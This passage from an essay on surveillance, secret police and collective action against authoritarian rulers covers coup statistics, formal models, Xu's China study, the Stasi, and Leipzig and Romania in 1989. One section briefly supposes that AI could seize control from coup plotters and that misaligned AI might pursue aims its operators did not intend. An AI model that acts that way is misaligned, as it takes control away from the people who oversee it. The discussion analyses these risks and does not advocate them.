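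However, Sharp's argument explicitly assumes a political system with significant civil liberties, and he accepted that secrecy may sometimes be necessary under a dictatorship. He also advised movements to choose replacements for arrested leaders and plan how to communicate if the authorities cut the usual channels. If a movement announced these plans, a government willing to act on them would know whom to arrest next and which backup channels to cut.

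Research on mass campaigns seems to support Sharp. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns and concluded that nonviolent ones succeeded far more often than violent ones (Weatherhead Center, *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*). *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019. Among 565 completed campaigns to overthrow a government or win territorial independence, 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns do better because they attract more people from more parts of society, which gives them more ways to win over soldiers, officials and business owners.

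The statistical evidence for this advantage is now disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's analysis and found that some results were misreported and others changed under modest, reasonable adjustments to the statistical models. They conclude that the data do not support a strong advantage in all circumstances, but not that nonviolence backfires.

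Even if nonviolent campaigns do have an advantage, that does not show whether movements can do without secrecy. Chenoweth and Stephan sorted campaigns by whether they used violence, not by whether they planned in the open, and a peaceful march may follow months of private meetings. Their data also cover only movements that grew into mass campaigns, so they cannot show how many groups tried to start openly and had their founders arrested in the first week.

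Nonviolent revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. About 65% succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did from 2010 to 2019, when only 8% of violent ones succeeded. Harvard's Ash Center reports on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. This figure is bleaker, perhaps because it covers different movements or years.

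Chenoweth thinks governments may have become better at dividing and infiltrating movements, but mostly blames changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. More campaigns had violent fringes, and many relied on street demonstrations when a general strike would have done more damage. Organizers used social media to assemble crowds at short notice, often without the quiet planning that lets a movement negotiate, change tactics and last. Online organizing also made participants easier to watch.

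The survival formula suggests how surveillance could contribute to this pattern. A public call to gather on Saturday needs very little secret preparation, so people can still make one when surveillance prevents months of secret planning. Heavy monitoring might therefore leave a country with many demonstrations but few organizations able to follow them up. Chenoweth's figures do not test this explanation, and movements may have turned to social media simply because it is convenient.

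Openness probably works best where something already protects the first few people who try it. That protection can come from privacy, from courts that release peaceful organizers, or from a following so large that arrests provoke more protest than they prevent. Sullivan's findings from Guatemala are consistent with movements preparing in private and then acting in public. An openly organized movement needs little secrecy where the law protects it, but if both privacy and legal protection disappear, it has to become large before the police act.

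### Plots among insiders

Crowds are not what most often removes a dictator. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish the cause for 303 of them:

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
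| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here include the dictator's inner circle and members of the government and security forces. They remain the largest group even excluding dictators who lasted less than a year.

*The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) argues that popular revolt accounts for a growing share of dictators' exits, while coups have declined since the Cold War. Revolts and coups can also overlap. Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in 1989 after a crowd of about 100,000 turned against him at his own rally and protests spread across the country, but the army's refusal to keep using force was also crucial.

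Insiders have a much easier task than the bus drivers. They already know one another and command troops or ministries, so they need fewer people and less time. Five officers who plot for four weeks have a 36% chance of avoiding discovery, even if each runs a 5% risk of exposure every week. At the same weekly risk, ten drivers planning for half a year have almost no chance. But a ruler knows which generals to watch, so a general's risk may be far higher than an ordinary citizen's.

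Svolik argues that only the threat of removal by allies effectively deters a dictator who wants to take power from them. He calls a regime in which this threat is credible a contested autocracy. But allies who are unsure whether a rebellion would succeed may let one seizure of power pass, and then another, until they can no longer resist. The ruler is then what Svolik calls an established autocrat, as Stalin became after his purges. A ruler who spies on allies could speed this up by making rebellion riskier. Yet allies also need reliable information about the ruler, and Svolik finds that regular meetings of bodies such as a politburo help by making attempts to grab power easier to see.

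Citizens and insiders affect each other's chances. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, assume that insiders, like protesters, will act only if enough of their peers do. A large protest reveals how citizens see the government, and every insider knows that the others have seen it too. Insiders therefore react more strongly than the information alone would justify. Casper and Tyson found that protests had a larger effect on coups where the media were free. Research in the Peace Science Digest also links protests, especially those near the capital, to coup attempts.

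A crowd can thus partly replace the private conversations that generals dare not have. Tyson and Smith, in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, examine a related case in which a regime's supporters must decide whether to stand by it while its opponents decide whether to rebel. The regime survives if:

*w* + *λE* > *R*

Here *R* is the share of opponents who rebel, *E* is the share of supporters who stay loyal, *λ* is the weight of supporters relative to opponents, and *w* is the regime's strength from other sources. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.5. If 80% of supporters stay loyal, the regime falls only if at least half of its opponents rebel. If loyalty drops to 20%, a fifth of opponents is enough. Each side must guess what the other will do, so news of weakness can encourage opponents to rebel and supporters to desert at the same time.

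Whose private coordination matters most therefore depends on the goal. If the goal is to replace a ruler, Svolik's counts suggest that coordination among insiders matters most. But insiders may want only a different ruler. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali removed Tunisia's president in 1987 and then held power until the uprising of 2011. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, 2022) argues that leaders liberalize when they have more to fear from the public and tighten their rule when they have more to fear from elites. If so, monitoring that silenced citizens but left generals able to plot would keep the ruler in danger while making concessions to the public less likely.

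## How the threat of revolt restrains a ruler

The threat of a revolt can change what a government does even if the revolt never happens. Suppose a government could save 10 million by cutting its bus drivers' wages, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the drivers would strike, which would cost it 40 million. The expected loss of 20 million is greater than the saving, so the government leaves wages alone and no strike takes place.

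Surveillance may give the government a cheaper option. If informers and phone monitoring cost 3 million and lowered the chance of a strike to 10%, the expected loss from a strike would fall to 4 million. Cutting wages and watching the drivers would then cost 7 million and save 10 million, so the government would make the cut. There would probably be no strike in this case either, so the absence of a strike doesn't show that the government was restrained. Researchers have to look for restraint in what governments spend and whom they arrest.

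Past revolts can keep the threat of another one credible for a long time. The English Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later British monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers peacefully, and one plausible reason is that they feared the same fate.

### The dictator's dilemma

A government can weigh the risk of revolt only if it has some idea how angry people are, and repression makes that harder to learn. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, and concluded that the more power a dictator has, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

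Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, used a mathematical model to work out when this is true. In the model, repression makes public praise less informative, but it also makes mobilizing the security forces cheaper, because they are already on the payroll. The ruler and the opposition both start out believing that the ruler is popular with probability *p*. People always praise a popular ruler. They praise an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression. After hearing praise, both sides put the chance that the ruler is popular at:

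*p̃* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

The opposition challenges an unmobilized ruler if the chance that the ruler is unpopular exceeds *k*, the cost of a challenge as a share of the value of holding power. A ruler who mobilizes always survives but pays for it. One who doesn't mobilize survives a challenge only by being truly popular. If *p* and *k* are both 0.4, three illustrative levels of repression give these results:

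| Repression | Chance that people praise an unpopular ruler | Chance that a praised ruler is popular | Cost of mobilizing, as a share of the value of power | What happens after praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 77% | 80% | The opposition holds back, and the ruler is safe without mobilizing |
| Middling | 60% | 53% | 55% | The opposition challenges, and the ruler gambles on being popular |
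| High | 90% | 43% | 20% | The ruler mobilizes, perhaps needlessly, and nobody challenges |

The dilemma therefore disappears when repression is low enough for praise to be believable. It also disappears when people complain openly, because the ruler then knows he must mobilize. When repression is high, the dilemma remains, but the ruler resolves it safely by paying for security. Rulers lose power only in the middle case, which arises if they were initially fairly unlikely to be popular. Gehlbach and colleagues think Nicolae Ceaușescu made this gamble in 1989. He had drawn cheering crowds to the same Bucharest square in 1968, and the jeers at his last rally visibly shocked him.

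Partly rigged elections can ease the dilemma. In the middle case, the ruler does best with an election that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular ruler wins about 74% of the time. A victory is then just convincing enough to deter a challenge, which raises the ruler's chance of survival from 53% to 88%. Ceaușescu lacked this option because Romanian ballots listed only approved candidates.

Gehlbach and colleagues assume that the ruler and the opposition know equally little. If surveillance left the ruler better informed, the ruler could mobilize only when the danger was real, and would have less need to gamble. Their model is useful for understanding when a ruler is in danger, but less useful for understanding whether danger leads to better treatment of citizens, because the ruler in the model cannot become more popular by changing policy.

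### Benefits for everyone or prison for a few

Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that dictators can prevent protest by repressing opponents or by co-optation, which means giving people benefits in exchange for support. Radicals are the most likely to organize a protest, so locking them up would be the most efficient method. But people hide their real political views (preference falsification), so the ruler can't tell who the radicals are and instead pays for services that everyone can use, such as welfare and clinics. These services don't win over the radicals, but they persuade moderates to stay at home, which leaves the radicals with too few people for a mass protest.

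For example, a town of 1,000 people might have ten radicals. Services that keep the moderates content cost 1 unit per resident, or 1,000 in total, and each arrest costs 20. If the police know who the ten radicals are, arresting them costs only 200. If only one arrest in ten catches a radical, the police need 100 arrests, which cost 2,000, so services are cheaper. Arrests become cheaper once more than one in five catches a radical. Even imperfect surveillance can therefore lead the ruler to choose arrests over services, although wrongful arrests can also anger contented residents, which would raise the required accuracy.

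On this account, not knowing who might rebel partly restrains a ruler. Residents with no thought of rebelling get a clinic because the government cannot tell them apart from those who might. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships without large incomes from oil or other resources, since a ruler with plenty of money can more easily afford both methods.

A government that has a list of its opponents can punish them in milder ways than prison. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed their names through the bureaucracy in a searchable program. Xu cites research that found that the listed voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

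### Surveillance and spending in Chinese counties

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security launched in 1998. The first phase linked databases of residents to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list booked a train to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

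Because different places got the system at different times, Xu could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places that got the system with the change over the same period in places that did not. If police spending rose by 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, the estimated effect would be 12 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if spending in both groups would have changed at the same rate without the system.

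Xu studied security spending using budgets from about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures (groups of counties) for completing the first phase, and Xu compared their counties with those in the other 280 or so prefectures. Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 11.6% more in the counties with completed systems. A second method, which adjusts for the previous year's spending, gave 3.6%, and Xu treats these two figures as the upper and lower bounds. A third method, which gives more weight to comparison counties with similar earlier trends, gave 6.9%.

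To study arrests, Xu compared counties with and without the street cameras, which about 660 pilot counties received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. A US congressional commission's database of political prisoners lists 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017. Counties with the cameras each detained about 0.1 more activists a year than other counties, or one more every ten years. The average was only 0.13 a year, so the number nearly doubled. The increase remained when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common.

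By contrast, welfare and farm spending grew less in counties that had completed the first phase, while education spending showed no clear difference. Counties with cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and nearly 5% lower grain output than the comparison implied. The numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not clearly change. Xu stresses that services still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere.

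Two other explanations fit the results less well. The cost of policing is unlikely to be the only reason counties cut welfare, because the shortfall in benefits was about 60% larger than the extra security spending. Some scholars expect surveillance to help officials learn what people need and spend money more efficiently, but Xu argues that a police system of street cameras is unlikely to have improved the delivery of farm aid.

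Xu's evidence has several weaknesses. Xu uses harvests as a rough measure of government support for farming, but places chosen for city cameras may have been urbanizing faster, which could have slowed farm output regardless of that support. Security budgets include ordinary crime-fighting, and the prisoner database is incomplete. The prefectures that finished the first phase early may have been better run or more worried about unrest, although earlier spending trends were similar and past arrests did not predict which counties received cameras. Xu also could not rule out that officials replaced general welfare with benefits for selected individuals.

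The difference in arrests had vanished by 2017. Local police may have caught most of the active dissidents by then, or citizens may have learned to hide, but Xu could not tell which. If citizens had learned to hide, officials might have reason to go back to broad benefits.

County leaders are also an imperfect stand-in for dictators. Protesters can damage a Chinese county leader's career but usually can't overthrow the state that appointed the leader, so the study most directly shows how officials behave when their superiors penalize unrest. A national ruler who fears losing power may have stronger reasons to keep the public content, or to lock people up. The evidence that surveillance increased arrests is stronger than the evidence that it reduced benefits, but Xu's theory predicts both.

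### Why some rulers allow opposition

Some rulers stop using repression even though their security forces are loyal, which is puzzling if repression works so well. Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, point out that broad repression also discourages the ruler's supporters. Curfews and bans on assembly make any political activity risky, including a rally for the government. Supporters also have little reason to act, because the regime stays in place unless someone opposes it. If opponents do manage to protest despite the repression, the ruler may have no supporters in the street to defend him.

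In Slantchev and Matush's model, a ruler who can repress severely enough does so, and nearly all opponents stay quiet. A ruler who can manage only moderate repression may do better to drop it. Opponents then become a real threat, which gives the ruler's supporters a reason to defend their privileges. Slantchev and Matush call this the authoritarian wager.

Under their formulas and the values they use, a strong regime that would win an open conflict 85% of the time has about a 76% chance of surviving if it represses severely, 68% if it permits opposition, and 58% if it represses moderately. If it could no longer repress severely, it would do best to permit opposition at once. A weaker regime, which would win only 60% of conflicts, has about a 52% chance of surviving if it permits opposition, so it would keep whatever repression it could manage. A small decline in the capacity to repress can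 therefore end repression suddenly in the stronger state.

Slantchev and Matush apply this to Eastern Europe in 1989. When Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the region's communist governments, he limited the repression they could rely on. Several of these governments then let opponents organize and found that almost nobody would defend them. Days before Poland's partly free election in June, the ruling party's Central Committee was discussing how the West would react if the opposition won no seats. The opposition won all but one of the seats open to it.

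But a ruler who permits opposition does not necessarily govern for the public's benefit. Slantchev and Matush also count Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution as a wager, since he let rebels attack local party leaders to force his own supporters into action. Mao strengthened his rule, and the turmoil brought violence rather than liberty.

The effect of surveillance on the wager depends on how well it distinguishes supporters from opponents. If it lets the ruler spare some supporters from repression, permitting opposition becomes more attractive, because more supporters will turn out. In Slantchev and Matush's simulations, this reverses only when the ruler can tell supporters from opponents almost perfectly. Repression then hardly touches supporters, and the ruler uses as much of it as possible. So better information does not steadily reduce tolerance in their model, unlike in Xu's. Slantchev and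 Matush leave out coups and mutinies, and assume that the ruler has already dealt with every opponent the police have identified. Surveillance that identified far more opponents would shrink the group of unknown citizens to whom their argument applies.

### Figures that everyone can see

Rulers may also fear information that spreads without any hidden network. For example, published figures showing that incomes fell across the whole country give citizens some common knowledge.

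Between 1980 and 2010, autocracies that reported more economic data to the World Bank were more likely to lose power through revolt or a transition to democracy. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with a 40–50% higher risk. More open autocracies also had more strikes and demonstrations. They had fewer coups, so openness was probably not just a sign of a weak government. But the pattern does not prove that published data caused the unrest, and the link was not statistically significant in the models with the most control variables.

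Rulers were less likely to be overthrown from below when the economy grew faster. This link seemed stronger where governments published more data, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. If that is right, mismanaging the economy is more dangerous for a ruler whose citizens can see the figures. Public information could then still restrain a ruler somewhat under heavy monitoring, but the ruler can respond by publishing less, and angry citizens still have to organize.

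### When there is nothing left to withhold

Even if the bus drivers could meet, plan and vote in complete secrecy, they would lose their leverage if the government could do without them. Suppose the chance of a strike is still 50%, but driverless buses reduce its cost from 40 million to 8 million. The expected loss falls to 4 million, the same as when monitoring made a strike unlikely, so the government goes ahead with the wage cut.

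In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole states. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, run the economy and serve as soldiers, which has given governments reasons to respond to what citizens want. If AI took over more of this work, people could lose influence gradually, without a sudden seizure of power. AI could also help the state stop protests before they began.

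David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, gave a historical version of the argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks democracy spread more because of competition between states than because of moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If AI did the producing and the fighting, that advantage would disappear.

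The nearest existing comparison to a government funded by AI is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or other resources and depends less on taxing its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process, makes this comparison. It supports the idea that the source of a government's money affects whom it must please, but oil wealth has not made rulers safe from their own workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers crippled the industry that paid for the Shah's government. The workers had leverage because the industry needed their labor to produce oil.

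Partial automation might increase the leverage of the remaining workers. A few hundred technicians who kept a country's data centres and power grid running could do more damage by walking out than thousands of bus drivers. But a ruler could afford to pay a few hundred people extremely well. Xu notes that buying off individuals is usually expensive because the cost rises with their number, and automation would make that number small. The technicians' leverage would then protect them, but other citizens would benefit only if the technicians used it on their behalf.

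### Soldiers and machines

Soldiers and police can refuse orders, as the Romanian army did in 1989. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may have relatives in it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces would remove this possibility of refusal. A crowd cannot win over a drone that follows its operator's orders, so a protest that would once have split the army might achieve nothing.

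According to Xu, surveillance already makes rulers less dependent on soldiers, because the police can stop protests before the army is needed. This may also lower the risk of a military takeover. In Slantchev and Matush's model, loyal machines would remove the main reason for the authoritarian wager, since the ruler would no longer need supporters to defend the regime.

A small group could instead stage an AI-enabled coup, using AI systems to do what once required the cooperation of many officers and officials. Needing fewer people would make the plot easier to hide. It would also weaken the checks that insiders place on one another and that the public places on rulers. However, the conspirators would have to trust the AI with much of the seizure of power, and with few people left to supervise the systems, AI might more easily take control from them.

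### Could people keep their leverage?

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument dispute who would lose power and whether people would let it happen. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had no economic value. Power could then concentrate among officials, business executives and owners of capital. But the reply finds little reason to think that these people would lose control too, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their operators did not intend. Whether these people keep control matters greatly for humanity's long-term future, but less for ordinary citizens, who lose their hold over the government either way.

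Ownership might replace work as a source of influence. If most people held shares in AI companies, they could live on the income and might vote as shareholders. But shares have value only while the state enforces property rights. A worker whose savings are seized can still earn a wage and threaten to stop working, while someone who lives entirely on investments can do neither if those are seized.

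Other proposals try to preserve the value of labour. Brookings, an American think tank, recommends promoting unions and collective bargaining, giving workers a say in how employers use technology, and changing taxes that make hiring people more expensive than buying AI. These measures would help most while employers still needed many workers. *Position* calls for token taxes to become law before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. But a government that relied on token taxes would resemble a rentier state, so the tax would protect citizens only if they kept some other power over how the government spent the revenue.

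Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but leave out the resistance it would provoke. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of losing their jobs and influence could set off strikes, protests or political campaigns long before AI had replaced most workers. The result could be restrictions on AI or serious social conflict instead of a smooth decline in human influence.

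This objection is strongest early on, when strikes still hurt the government and soldiers can still refuse orders. It also depends on people being able to organize in time. If monitoring spread faster than automation, the government might still depend heavily on workers who could no longer organize a strike. If automation came first, workers might be free to organize but have nothing the government needed. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed if it begins while the government still needs people's cooperation and they can still organize to withhold it.

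## What secret police have done to opposition

Long before facial recognition, some governments used informers, opened letters and tapped telephones to try to catch opposition while it was still organizing. Political scientists call this preventive repression, as opposed to crushing a protest once it has begun. The best record of how it works comes from East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi). Protesters occupied its offices in the winter of 1989–90 and saved many of the files its officers had not yet destroyed.

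### From a tip to a broken group

The Stasi relied above all on informers, ordinary citizens who kept their normal jobs while secretly reporting on colleagues, neighbours and friends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that Stasi officers chose whom to recruit and generally turned volunteers away. Before approaching a candidate, an officer studied the person's life and usually looked for something compromising. The historian Gary Bruce, in Spiekermann's *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), describes a man who agreed to inform so that the Stasi would not reveal his past as a concentration camp guard. When another informer asked to stop because his Christian faith forbade spying, the officer asked whether he liked his teaching job, and the man kept informing.

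Historians disagree about how typical such pressure was. Lichter and colleagues accept the view that the Stasi very rarely compelled anyone, while Bruce found many cases of coercion in the files of two rural districts. People could refuse without being punished, though they did not know this at the time. They could also escape by telling a friend about the approach, because the Stasi had no use for a candidate who had broken secrecy.

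An informer's report could lead the Stasi to open an operational case, a formal investigation of a suspected opponent. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, a case generally began with a hint that someone had broken East German law, after which officers made enquiries about the suspect's family, friends and colleagues and drew up a plan of measures. In *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"*, Erich Mielke (1976), the minister in charge, told officers to establish "who is who?" in each area they watched and to recruit new informers wherever they found a gap.

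From the mid-1970s the plan often involved covert harassment, which the Stasi called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2024) explains that East Germany was by then under closer Western observation, and its leaders wanted repression to look less brutal from outside. Mielke's guidelines defined the method as provoking, exploiting and deepening conflicts among opponents. Officers sent anonymous letters, circulated compromising photographs and spread rumours, including that a member of a group was an informer. The Stasi also had students barred from university and workers passed over for promotion, and made trouble for their relatives.

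*Zersetzung* attacked the trust that private coordination needs. Bus drivers planning an illegal strike may stop meeting if they hear that one of them reports to the police, and then the police don't have to arrest anybody. After an arrest, the remaining drivers would at least know whose side the arrested driver was on. The approval rules suggest how seriously the Stasi took groups. According to Stasi-Mediathek, a departmental or district head could approve a plan against an ordinary individual, but a plan against an organization, group or prominent person needed the signature of the minister or his deputy.

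Repression largely worked in East German factories. Strikes and brief walkouts were still part of working life in the early 1950s, but the historian Jens Gieseke reports in Spiekermann's collection that they later fell to almost nothing. Workers kept complaining about wages, prices and shortages, and most did not fear punishment for it. The Stasi classed such complaints as "politically unclear" rather than "hostile". Like the Chinese censors whom King and colleagues studied, it treated complaints differently from collective action.

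### How many people it took

By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to the BStU, the agency that took over its files. The informer count has changed with new research. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the previous estimate as 174,000, and Lichter and colleagues use 142,000 for the 1980s. Roughly 40% of the network were people Bruce does not consider informers in the classical sense, such as those who only lent the Stasi a flat for meetings.

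*Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) cites figures for two other secret police forces, Romania's Securitate and the Soviet NKVD under Stalin. The last column below shows each country's approximate population divided by the number of informers.

| Secret police | Year | Informers | People per informer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasi (East Germany) | 1989 | 189,000 | about 90 |
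| Securitate (Romania) | 1989 | 450,000 | about 50 |
| NKVD (Soviet Union) | 1934 | about 500,000 | about 320 |

These forces did not all count informers in the same way, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Still, the NKVD had by far the thinnest informer network and was by far the deadliest. It shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, most of whom had not organized any opposition. A secret police force that doesn't know who its opponents are can still prevent organizing if it kills on that scale.

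### What human surveillance missed

Informers created a lot of work for Stasi officers. In 1988 the Stasi's office in Perleberg, a rural district of some 90,000 people, had 18 operational officers and about 624 informers, or roughly 35 informers per officer. The officers held 2,168 meetings with them that year, between three and four per informer. In busier years the informers produced more than 5,000 reports, or about 280 for each officer to read, check and compare with other reports. Across the country the Stasi left behind about 111 kilometres of shelved records, far more than its staff could have studied closely.

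Much of the information that informers gave the Stasi was poor. Stasi officers earned promotions and bonuses partly by recruiting informers and meeting them often, so they had a reason to recruit whoever was easiest to get. About half of all informers belonged to the ruling Socialist Unity Party, compared with only one in five adults. This exasperated the Stasi's leaders, because people knew who the party members were and were careful around them. Coerced informers were often useless, too. In a 1953 guideline, the Stasi complained that heavy-handed recruitment was producing informers who told different people different things.

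People also used the Stasi for their own ends. A 70-year-old man reported that his cleaning lady was a Western spy, and officers investigated for a year before concluding that he was taking revenge on her for rejecting his advances. Another case, against a sports teacher accused of mixing with former Nazis, took two years and turned out to stem from a personality clash.

The Stasi concentrated on people trying to escape to the West, on economic problems and on the loyalty of officials and managers, rather than watching everyone equally. From 1961, 70 to 80% of its arrests concerned attempts to leave the country. Gieseke concludes that people could live at some distance from the Stasi if they accepted their place, and he considers the idea of total penetration misleading. The BStU, by contrast, describes all of East German society as under total surveillance. The Perleberg figures fit Gieseke's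 view better. At least 40% of monitoring operations there began with intercepted mail or with tips from people such as headteachers and factory managers, not with the 600 or so regular informers.

Even good information had to reach someone willing to act on it. At a meeting on 31 August 1989, Mielke asked his district chiefs whether an uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it was not, because the Stasi was there to prevent one. The Leipzig chief admitted that the public mood was bad but said the party's power was secure. Four days later, the first of that autumn's Monday demonstrations took place in Leipzig. Erich Honecker, who led East Germany until October 1989, later said he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because Western media carried the same news.

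The Stasi also had informers among the opposition's leaders. One of them, Wolfgang Schnur, was a lawyer who led one of the new parties into the free election of March 1990. As Gieseke recounts in *The History of the Stasi*, civil rights activists had received anonymous letters that January naming his Stasi unit and one of his code names, but they kept quiet because they had no proof. Schnur filed a complaint for defamation before evidence from his home town of Rostock exposed him. An informer in that position can betray plans, but to keep his cover he also has to do the work of a real activist, which for Schnur included defending dissidents the state had put on trial.

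### Leipzig

The Protestant churches were the largest institutions in East Germany that the party did not run. They sheltered small peace and environmental groups, and from 1982 the Church of St Nicholas in Leipzig held prayers for peace every Monday at five o'clock. The Stasi knew about these meetings and had informers in the groups. But closing a well-known church would have caused an international scandal, so the meetings went on year after year.

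Emigration turned these meetings into demonstrations. When Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans on 11 September 1989, tens of thousands left within weeks. At first, many of the people who gathered outside St Nicholas wanted permission to emigrate and chanted "We want out!" Others began to answer "We're staying here!", which worried the government more, because those people meant to change the country. Emigration may have weakened the opposition by removing some of its boldest members, but it also showed those who stayed how many of their neighbours had been unhappy.

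West German television reached most of East Germany and reported the exodus and the protests, so a viewer in Leipzig knew that other viewers had seen the same pictures. Television was not essential everywhere, since thousands of people clashed with police at Dresden's main station in early October even though much of the area had poor reception.

The Monday crowds grew quickly. The figures below are rough, and estimates for the largest crowds differ by tens of thousands:

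| Monday | Approximate number of demonstrators in Leipzig |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,000 |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | more than 100,000 |
| 23 October | more than 200,000 |
| 6 November | 400,000 or more |

Threshold models predict this kind of growth, and hardly any of it depended on secret planning. Everybody in Leipzig knew the time and place of the weekly prayers, so organizers had much less to arrange in private, and there was no secret meeting place for the Stasi to uncover. Without a protected church, however, the meetings would probably not have lasted the seven years it took for them to become so well known.

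The night of 9 October could have ended in a massacre. The East German government had publicly defended China's killing of protesters that June. On 6 October a Leipzig newspaper printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to defend socialism "with weapon in hand" if necessary. Several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen took up positions in the city, and hospitals prepared for casualties. The party sent hundreds of its members to fill the pews of St Nicholas, where they heard the pastor preach non-violence.

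That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur, two other well-known citizens and three local party secretaries issued an appeal for calm and dialogue, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. About 70,000 people then began marching around the ring road. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, for instructions. Krenz promised to call back. Hackenberg had no answer and faced a far larger crowd than anyone had expected, so he let the police withdraw to defensive positions. By the time Krenz called to approve the decision, the march was nearly over. Two activists had filmed it from a church tower, and West German television showed the footage the next evening.

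The Stasi had noticed everything important that night. The local leaders knew the crowd was coming and had enough armed men to attack it. They chose not to, partly because the crowd was so large and peaceful and partly because nobody in Berlin would take responsibility for ordering bloodshed. Better surveillance would have made little difference by then. It could have helped the Stasi years earlier, if the government had been willing to shut the church groups down.

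### Romania

Romania's government was willing to shut down almost any independent activity. *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (Hall, 2000) cites a June 1989 count of 13 independent organizations in neighbouring Bulgaria and two based inside Romania, neither of which had publicly named its leaders. A few intellectuals protested openly, but nobody joined them. The Securitate also spread rumours that critics inside the party were serving the Soviet Union, which isolated them in a strongly anti-Russian country.

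The uprising began at a church, one of the few places where people could still meet. László Tőkés, a pastor of the Hungarian Reformed Church in the western city of Timișoara, had criticized the government's treatment of the Hungarian minority. The authorities told him months ahead that they would evict him on 15 December 1989. On the Sunday before, he asked his congregation to come and witness it. A senior member of his church told local Baptists and Pentecostals, whom officials had also harassed, and by the evening of the 15th more than a thousand people had gathered. Students joined the next day, and the protest turned against the government itself.

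Hall argues that Romania's rulers were unprepared because they believed they were in control. Officials thought Tőkés mattered only to a small sect, so they saw no need to hide their plans for him. When the protest spread on 17 December, security forces and soldiers fired on the crowd and killed almost a hundred people. The government then sent party officials into the factories to tell workers that drunken hooligans had wrecked the city. Many workers did not know how serious the violence was until these officials arrived, and some began forming strike committees the same day.

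The army was less reliable than the Securitate because its ranks were full of conscripts. Two hundred soldiers went to a Timișoara factory to get its workers, most of them women, back to work. The women demanded heat, underwear and chocolate for their children, as the soldiers' own families might have. By 20 December the army was returning to barracks, and as many as 100,000 people, almost a third of the city, filled the centre. Two days later in Bucharest, officers withdrew armoured vehicles guarding the party's headquarters, apparently on their own initiative. Nicolae Ceaușescu fled by helicopter, although the Securitate men inside the building were heavily armed and, according to an army officer who was there, ready to fight.

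More than 1,100 people died in the revolution, over 900 of them after Ceaușescu fled. Hall blames most of these later deaths on Securitate loyalists who used small units, faked radio traffic and anonymous telephone calls to seem far more numerous than they were. Others blame frightened soldiers who fired on one another and alarms spread by the new leaders. If Hall is right, the loyalists were trying to start a cascade of defections back to the old government by persuading soldiers who had changed sides that it was about to return.

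### How much the fall of these governments proves

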